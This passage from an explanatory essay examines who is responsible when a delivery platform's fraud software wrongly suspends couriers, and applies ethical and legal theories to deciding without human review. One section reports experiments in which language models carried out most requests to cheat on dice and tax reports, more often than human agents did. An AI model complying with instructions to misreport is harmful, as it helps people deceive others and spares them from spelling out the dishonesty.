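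When no person made the decision, it helps to have named someone in advance to answer for the system. Similarly, the chief executives of American brokers must certify their firms' trading controls every year. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that responsibility for a decision requires both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it, and that nobody has both when AI agents produce changes faster than reviewers can understand them. They therefore suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of changes, or for the system, instead of for each approval.

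The person named also needs real authority and information, because otherwise naming them only determines in advance who will be blamed. At the delivery platform, they would need the power to raise the threshold or pause suspensions, and a weekly count of the suspensions that turned out to be wrong.

Some software may have no organisation behind it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for harm when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise take an agent's funds. This seems sensible for an agent without an owner, but a company that could pay the courier should not be able to tell him to sue its software instead.

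### When a gap may be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, though most writers on the subject treat them as a problem. His reason is that some choices are tragic, meaning that every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may feel guilty whichever she chooses. If she hands the choice to a colleague, the colleague suffers instead. Present-day machines can make such a choice without distress, but this relieves people only if nobody then traces the responsibility back to them.

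Di Nucci, another philosopher, objects that people who delegate a choice remain fully responsible for the result, even if others come to share that responsibility. On this view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when any direct choice would have left someone feeling guilty, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. Danaher recognises that companies could use machines to hide their part in a harm. For example, critics say that Facebook cited the complexity of its algorithms to deny responsibility for anti-Semitic advertising. Organisations should therefore discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

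Few operational risk decisions are tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, and an organisation should not describe a decision that way if a few more employees would have made it easy. There was a correct answer to whether the courier delivered six meals, and his photographs showed it. Setting the threshold comes closer to a tragic choice, because a higher one protects couriers at the expense of customers and restaurants. But the platform could have avoided much of this conflict by hearing appeals within a day.

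### Blame on the nearest operator

Danaher also warns that a rush to fill every gap can lead to scapegoating. Elish (2019) named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber.

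Suppose the delivery platform had employed a night supervisor to watch suspensions on a screen that didn't show the delivery photographs. After a newspaper reports the courier's case, the platform dismisses the supervisor for missing the mistake. The supervisor seemed to be responsible for the suspensions but had no way to tell an innocent courier from a guilty one.

The person nearest to a failure is sometimes partly at fault. A technician at Knight missed a server, although the firm had not required anyone to check the work. A useful test is whether a competent replacement with the same information, time and powers would have done better. If not, dismissing the employee will not protect the next person the system affects.

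### Setting goals and leaving the means to software

The platform's executive asked for a 20 per cent cut in losses and did not say how to achieve it. Experiments suggest that people behave less honestly when they can delegate in this way. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 experiments, many based on a dice game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it.

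| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study had 801 participants. All except those in the group that reported its own rolls could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved much as people had in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think setting a goal lets people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. Honesty also fell when participants had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, so delegation itself may weaken honesty somewhat.

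The 15 per cent figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted every setting below full accuracy as cheating, and some participants may not have seen a middle setting as a lie, though the result held when the dial's labels changed. The stakes were also tiny, and people might be more careful when a courier's rent depends on their choice.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the dice game, and for only slightly more in a game about declaring income for tax. People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Of the six warnings the researchers tried, an explicit ban at the end of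 the user's instructions worked best. The researchers tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may refuse more often.

Delegating does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to software in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

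The dice game is only a rough parallel, because the executive was not cheating, but setting a goal can also let people avoid saying other things they would rather not say. Few executives would sign an order to suspend 100 innocent couriers a week and leave them without pay for nine days. The 20 per cent target helped produce that result without anyone having to write it down. A board could require managers to state the expected number of wrongful suspensions next to the expected savings, and name an error rate above which the software must stop. Organisations that replace staff with software also lose people who might refuse, like the Michigan employees who were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud.

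### What each party could have known and changed

| | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The update moved some entrances by hundreds of metres | Check large changes before releasing them |
| Model vendor | The model relied heavily on location | Warn customers, or have the model also check for a delivery photograph |
| Risk manager | One in five suspensions would be wrong | Raise the threshold, or have staff look at the photographs first |
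| Executive | Appeals took nine days | Hire more staff, or pay couriers while they waited |
| Board | The report left out wrongful suspensions | Ask for the number before approving the system |

The risk manager, the executive and the board could not have known that the software would suspend this courier that week. But they could all have known that it would suspend many innocent people, and each could have reduced the number or the harm. The claim that nobody had enough control or knowledge is therefore false of the policy that led to the suspension, although it is true of the suspension itself.

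The executive seems most open to blame. If 100 innocent couriers a week each lose £810, their losses total £81,000, while two more employees might cost £1,500 and could review almost all of the 500 suspensions at ten minutes each. Blame is fair if the executive knew roughly how large the harm was or avoided finding out. The risk manager deserves some blame for the threshold, but less if the executive had ignored a warning about it. The board should have asked an obvious question. The supplier may deserve no blame, because even a careful company will sometimes put an entrance in the wrong place.

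These judgements depend on what the parties told each other. If the vendor had concealed the error rate, much of the blame would move from the risk manager to the vendor.

The vendor knows the model better, while the platform knows more about the couriers and decides what happens to them. The vendor should therefore disclose what data it trained the model on, how often the model is wrong at each threshold and which uses it has not tested. It should also report any faults it finds later. The platform should test the model on its own couriers, decide what action a score leads to and give couriers a working way to appeal. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

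### Duties that remain when nobody is to blame

Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to account for it publicly, nobody to pay damages, or nobody who had a duty to prevent it. An organisation can deal with most of these gaps without settling who deserves blame.

The platform should have the first duty to explain, because the courier already deals with the platform. It can get the facts from the vendor and the supplier, and should not send him to ask them. He needs to hear that the map was wrong, that the software relied on it and that no employee looked at his photographs until the ninth day.

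To repair the harm, the platform should restore his account and remove any record of suspected fraud. It should also search for other couriers who delivered to the same block after the update, since some of them may not have appealed. The supplier has to correct the map, and the platform has to change the process that made someone lose nine days' work because of one wrong address.

The platform should pay the £810 at once and recover it from the supplier later if their contract allows. The courier never signed that contract, so he should not have to wait for the two companies to settle their dispute. The platform can pay him without admitting that anyone behaved badly.

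When a harm was nobody's fault, society can spread the cost. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance, and Danaher suggests social insurance funds for serious harms that nobody anticipated when delegating a tragic choice. Spread over three million deliveries a week, for example, the couriers' £81,000 would come to less than 3p per delivery. But a fund that paid for every wrongful suspension would remove the platform's reason to prevent them. If the platform had to pay the £81,000 a week itself, it would probably hire the two employees. A fund would therefore suit unforeseeable harms, or cases in which the company has gone bankrupt, better than a known error rate of one in five.

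## What ethical theories say about deciding without review

Ethical theories disagree about whether the platform should have let its software suspend people without human review, which is a separate question from who is responsible for a wrongful suspension. Applying each theory to the same hypothetical case shows why they disagree.

A delivery platform's software flags 1,000 couriers who seem to be keeping meals they have marked as delivered. It suspends them all at once, and 100 of them are innocent. If employees reviewed the cases first, they would clear 40 of the innocent couriers, leaving 60 wrongful suspensions. But 150 of the 900 real frauds would then run for another week. Assume these costs:

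- A wrongful suspension costs the courier £1,000, made up of ten days' earnings at £90 and £100 in late fees.
- Each fraud costs the platform £150 a week in refunds to customers.
- Reviewing 1,000 cases at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours and costs £7,500.

### Total harm

Consequentialists judge a policy by its results for everyone, and in the simplest version they add up the gains and losses. Review saves 40 couriers £1,000 each, or £40,000 in total. It also allows £22,500 of extra fraud and costs £7,500 in staff time, so reviewing the cases first leaves people £10,000 better off overall.

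That verdict would reverse if each fraud cost more than about £217 a week. Harm to outsiders could also reverse it. Suppose the fraudsters rent their accounts to strangers who have had no background check, and a stranger assaults a customer once in every 1,000 weeks of such use. If an assault does £100,000 of harm, 150 extra weeks add £15,000 of expected harm, which is more than the £10,000 gained from review. A suspended courier's children and landlord are also outsiders, and the £1,000 leaves out any losses they suffer.

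These harms are expected rather than actual. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, anyone who judges only by the actual result has to call the decision right, which few people would accept. Hansson notes that expected harm is a good guide when similar decisions recur often, because good and bad luck then even out. Expected harm therefore suits a platform that suspends thousands of couriers.

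However, a sum of harms ignores who suffers them. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory can send its only qualified repairman to stop a gas leak, with a 90 per cent chance that he dies, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so the sum favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. The couriers would be in a similar position if each fraud cost £300 a week. Review would then cost £52,500 and save £40,000, so the sum would favour letting 40 innocent people lose their work to save money for others.

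Consequentialists can reply that £1,000 matters more to a courier who is behind on the rent than to a large company. If they counted each pound a courier loses as £1.50, review would be worthwhile even at £300 a week. This is a good reply in this case, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks no saving elsewhere can justify punishing an innocent person.

### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson objects that analysts often treat risks as if they simply existed, when people take them or impose them on others. But the obvious alternatives to adding up harms also have problems. An absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises other people's chance of being killed. Requiring consent from everyone put at risk would let any one resident stop everyone else from driving.

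Hansson's own solution is a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may sometimes override. People may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all get to drive. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles.

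| | Exposed to wrongful suspension | Benefit from fast suspensions | Make the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest couriers | Yes | Only if the platform shares the savings | No |
| Customers | No | Yes, through fewer missing meals | No |
| Managers and owners | No | Yes | Yes |

The people who decide also benefit, while the couriers face all of the risk and may get nothing in return. On this view, the platform should not let the software suspend people without human review. Review would reduce the unfairness but not remove it, because 60 innocent couriers would still lose £1,000 each for other people's benefit. This conclusion would change if the platform shared the savings with its couriers and compensated everyone it wrongly suspended.

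Any platform can claim that honest couriers benefit when it removes thieves, so a critic could object that "fair" is too vague. But couriers' representatives could check that claim by asking how much of the money saved went into couriers' pay.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so many tiny losses do not outweigh one large one. They disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

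*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, on which a person's complaint against a policy depends on how good or bad the policy's prospects are for that person beforehand. On the ex post view, the complaint depends on what the people actually harmed lose.

Suppose the platform has 100,000 honest couriers who are equally likely to be wrongly suspended, and it passes the costs of fraud and review on to them through lower pay. Review reduces each courier's expected loss from wrongful suspension by 40p. If fraud costs £150 a week, review costs each courier 30p, so both views favour it. If fraud costs £300 a week, review costs each courier 52.5p, so every courier has better prospects without it. On the ex ante view, the software may then decide alone. On the ex post view, review is still required, because a courier who loses £1,000 has a far stronger complaint than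 one who loses 52.5p.

The ex ante conclusion depends on couriers facing similar risks. Suppose half of the 100 wrongful suspensions fall on 1,000 couriers in shared houses, because the software treats several accounts at one address as a sign of a fraud ring, so that each of these couriers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongful suspension. If review cut that chance to 3 per cent, it would be worth £20 to each of them, and the ex ante view would then require it.

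Several philosophers reject the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the view cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If every courier could expect to benefit from the policy beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint those harmed by it have, yet most people would think the platform owes them something.

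Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the ex ante view gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. If a manager saw the names of the 40 couriers whom review would save, their chance of suspension without review would rise from tiny to certain. The verdict would then change, although nothing about the couriers had. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for ignorance of who will be harmed. The platform's case may involve little objective risk, because a fixed program given the same data will suspend the same people every time it runs.

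Following the ex post view can be absurdly expensive. Someone who loses £1,000 has a stronger complaint than someone who loses £50, so the view seems to require review even if it costs 100,000 couriers £50 each (£5 million in total) to save 40 people £1,000 each (£40,000 in total). Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that occurs and the risks people have to live under. This may better describe what matters, but it does not by itself determine when review is too expensive.

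Compensation would remove much of the disagreement. With fraud at £300 a week, paying all 100 wrongly suspended couriers £1,000 each would cost every courier £1. Reviewing the cases and compensating the remaining 60 would cost about £1.13. Both views could then accept the cheaper policy, as long as the money made up for the loss, which it would not do for a courier who had been evicted in the meantime.

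### Respect for persons

Kantian ethics holds that respecting people means treating them as able to give and understand reasons, and never merely as a means to someone else's ends. A platform that takes away people's work without asking for their side fails to do this, even if they are guilty. The 900 fraudsters therefore have a claim to a hearing too, regardless of how many mistakes review would correct.

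Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They also argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the decision. For example, a delivery platform might record that a courier abandoned six meals, but not that he had stopped to help an injured cyclist.

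This argument supports review only if the reviewers listen to the couriers. Having an employee approve hundreds of suspensions a day without contacting anyone is no more respectful to couriers than leaving the decisions to software.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision, of which Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known legal version. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers the main arguments for such a right when governments use machine learning, and rejects them all:

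- Accuracy: where people and software can both do a task, software often makes fewer mistakes. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using an effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found them far less often.
- Dignity: appearing before an official can be humiliating. The official may dislike the person or judge them in a hurry, while software is at least impersonal.
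- The chance to give reasons: a woman called Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check, which came to light only when a conscientious employee looked into it. But people with bad cases would appeal too, and reviewers cannot always tell who is lying.
- The right to receive reasons: officials often give none, and the designers of a system have already built their reasons into it.
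- Limits on power: scattered individuals with a right to appeal are poorly placed to restrain a government or a large company.

Huq also warns that human discretion can make a system worse. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places.

Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the software should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's common performance standards. In a later Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq explains that this right does not entitle people to a correct decision in every case. Reviewers should therefore examine the whole system's performance as well as individual complaints.

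For the platform, this means repairing the software first. If the rule about shared addresses causes 50 of the 100 wrongful suspensions, removing it would help more innocent couriers than review would, and without a week's delay. The change might also let some fraud rings escape, so the platform would need to test it.

However, Huq's argument is weaker here than it first appears. The case assumes that reviewers correct 40 mistakes without wrongly clearing anyone, so the worry that they would add errors does not apply. Huq also limits the argument to tasks that suit machine learning, mainly predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Huq accepts that software may be unsuitable where the main purpose is to assign blame. A finding of fraud depends on intent, so it may not be a decision Huq thinks machines should make.

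A courier suspended this week also gains nothing from a repair next month. Huq replies that a mistake alone does not wrong anyone, since even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But criminal courts give defendants a chance to answer the charge first, which the couriers lack.

### Due process

Michigan's claimants sued the state for violating due process, the right to fair notice and a chance to be heard before losing something important. American constitutional law requires governments, but not private platforms, to respect this right. The moral argument for it also applies to private platforms, because losing one's income is just as serious when a company is responsible.

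American courts decide how much process is necessary using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the person's interest, the errors that an extra safeguard would prevent, and its cost to the government. In the couriers' case, review prevents 40 errors of £1,000 each in every 1,000 cases, so it is worth £40 a case. It costs £30 a case, so it passes the test. If fraud cost £300 a week, review would cost £52.50 a case and fail. In practice, the test is close to the consequentialist calculation.

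Jerry Mashaw, an administrative law scholar, criticised the court for treating accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. In a passage Huq quotes, Mashaw wrote that people need to explain their actions and that losing the chance "denies our self-worth". On this view, the couriers should have a chance to reply even when hearing them costs more than it saves.

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automation makes parts of the traditional hearing ineffective, because people receive notices that explain too little and the officials who hear their cases are prone to automation bias. Citron adds that the *Eldridge* test is bad at weighing the high fixed cost of working out a system's logic against benefits that build up over many cases. Suppose it would cost £20,000 to discover that the shared-address rule is faulty, while the rule costs innocent couriers £50,000 in this batch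 alone. No single courier's £1,000 loss would justify the expense, so the platform could hold one hearing after another without finding the fault.

Citron therefore wants investigators to examine the system instead of relying on individuals to challenge it. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) propose letting regulators test scoring systems for accuracy and fairness, while people keep a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions based on wrong scores. Their proposal combines Huq's attention to the whole system with the individual hearing that Huq considers unnecessary. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article that Citron co-wrote, argues that government agencies should adopt such tools only when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy, so saving money would not be enough.

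The platform should therefore tell couriers what it suspects and hear their answers before it suspends them. Danger could justify suspending them first, for example if a stranger who had threatened a customer was using the account. If the platform fears that any warning would give thieves time to steal more, it could use a short suspension with back pay, as suggested earlier for Uber's drivers. If it cleared all 100 innocent couriers after a day, their back pay would total only £9,000.

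### Freedom from arbitrary power

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. The couriers' position is far less extreme, but all 100,000 of them, including those who have never been suspended, depend on a platform that could change its rules tomorrow.

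Review by the platform's own employees does little about this, because the same company still writes the rules and judges the cases. The couriers need a way to make the platform take their interests into account, such as independent appeals and a say in the rules. They would also be freer if they could easily move to another platform.

Managers who choose the threshold can lower it overnight without asking anyone, so their power is still arbitrary even if the software prevents favouritism among supervisors.

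The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman use "arbitrary" in a different sense, to describe a decision that does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a lender's model rejects good customers because of an accident in its data. One medical system that seemed to detect pneumonia was partly detecting the word "PORTABLE", which a portable scanner stamped on its images. Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision does not normally wrong the person it affects, because a lender has no duty to that person to pursue its own profits efficiently.

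Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem arises when the same system shuts the same people out of a whole sector, as can happen when banks share one fraud model. A single platform may still wrong its couriers. Creel and Hellman mostly discuss applicants for jobs and loans, and they accept that promises can create extra duties. Couriers who already work for a platform have usually relied on its rules, so it may owe them such duties.

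One proposal is to choose at random among several equally accurate models for each decision. A qualified job applicant whom one model overlooks but another would select then has a chance of getting an interview somewhere. This works less well for suspensions, because a platform may check its couriers every week. An honest courier whom one of five models would flag could expect a suspension about every five weeks. An appeal that permanently corrected the mistake would help that courier more.

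### Shareholders and stakeholders

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money as possible for a company's owners, within the law and ethical custom. The platform pays for both the refunds and the reviewers. If other couriers take over the deliveries of those it suspends, it loses nothing by suspending innocent people. Review then costs the owners £30,000 and earns them nothing, so on Friedman's view managers should let the software decide alone.

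On Friedman's view, managers should review the cases if the law requires it, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does, or if replacing a courier costs the platform more than £750. He argued mainly that managers who spend the owners' money on social causes are in effect taxing people without having been elected. That is a fair point about charitable donations, but it is less convincing when the company itself causes the harm. Laws can also be slow to protect people. In the Uber case, the fine came four years after the last suspension. Ethical custom arguably already forbids accusing people of theft without asking for their side.

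Under stakeholder theory, which R. Edward Freeman set out in 1984, managers should consider everyone who affects the company or is affected by it. The couriers' £40,000 therefore counts, so review is the better policy. But the theory has no fixed rule for weighing one group against another. With fraud at £300 a week, a manager could defend either policy, and critics say that managers who answer to every group can't be held to account by any of them.

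The platform could reduce this problem by publishing the trade-off it has made, which here is 3.75 extra weeks of fraud for each innocent courier that review saves. Couriers, customers and owners could then argue about whether that is acceptable.

### What Mason's framework captures and misses

Specialists in information systems often begin with four issues that Richard Mason identified in 1986. Mason, in *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age*, named them privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility, or PAPA. They raise useful questions about the couriers:

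- Privacy: couriers may have agreed to share their location and their address separately, but not to let the platform combine the two to look for fraud rings. Mason warned that combining harmless facts can reveal more than people meant to disclose.
- Accuracy: who is responsible for errors in the couriers' records, and how will the platform make up for the harm?
- Property: Mason asked how experts should be paid when software takes over their knowledge. The fraud analysts whose past decisions trained the model could ask the same.
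- Accessibility: can a suspended courier see the evidence?

Mason's best example concerns accuracy. Louis Marches made his home loan payment at his bank every month, and a teller stamped his coupon book. One September the bank's computer showed no payment. Marches brought in the stamped book, but the teller, the head teller and the branch manager all believed the screen. The bank then refused his later payments because its records showed him in arrears, and it foreclosed on the house. His wife, who was recovering from a heart attack, had a stroke when she heard. The couple sued and received $268,000.

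The story also shows that the framework leaves out what an organisation does with its information. Three employees reviewed the case with the proof in front of them, and none corrected the mistake. In the couriers' case, the platform's data could be accurate, since several couriers really do live at one address, and the suspension could still be unjust. Mason's four issues do not separately cover where to set a threshold, how long a suspension may last before someone reviews it, or whether employees have the power to overrule the computer. They are a good checklist for the data, but judging the decision requires one of the other theories.

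### Where the theories agree and conflict

If fraud costs £150 a week, only shareholder primacy clearly supports letting the software suspend couriers without any check. If fraud costs £300 a week, consequentialism and ex ante contractualism may also support this, because both let savings outweigh the harm to a few. The other theories mostly give the same answer at either amount, but they differ on whether the couriers most need a hearing, compensation, better software or an independent appeal.

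| Theory | Fraud costs £150 a week | Fraud costs £300 a week | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Review first | Software alone | Serious danger to outsiders, or giving more weight to couriers' losses |
| Fair exchange of risks | Neither policy is fair without compensation | The same | Compensation and a share of the savings |
| Ex ante contractualism | Review first | Software alone | Some couriers facing a much higher risk |
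| Ex post contractualism | Review first | Review first | Compensation that fully repairs the loss |
| Respect for persons | A real hearing first | The same | Reviewers who do not listen |
| Right to a well-calibrated machine decision | Repair the software | The same | A decision that mainly assigns blame |
| Due process, on Mashaw's view | Notice and a chance to reply first | The same | A danger that cannot wait |
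| Freedom from arbitrary power | An independent appeal, with or without review | The same | Couriers who can easily work elsewhere |
| Shareholder primacy | Software alone | Software alone | A legal duty, or a high cost of replacing couriers |
| Stakeholder theory | Review first | Either policy | How managers weigh each group's interests |
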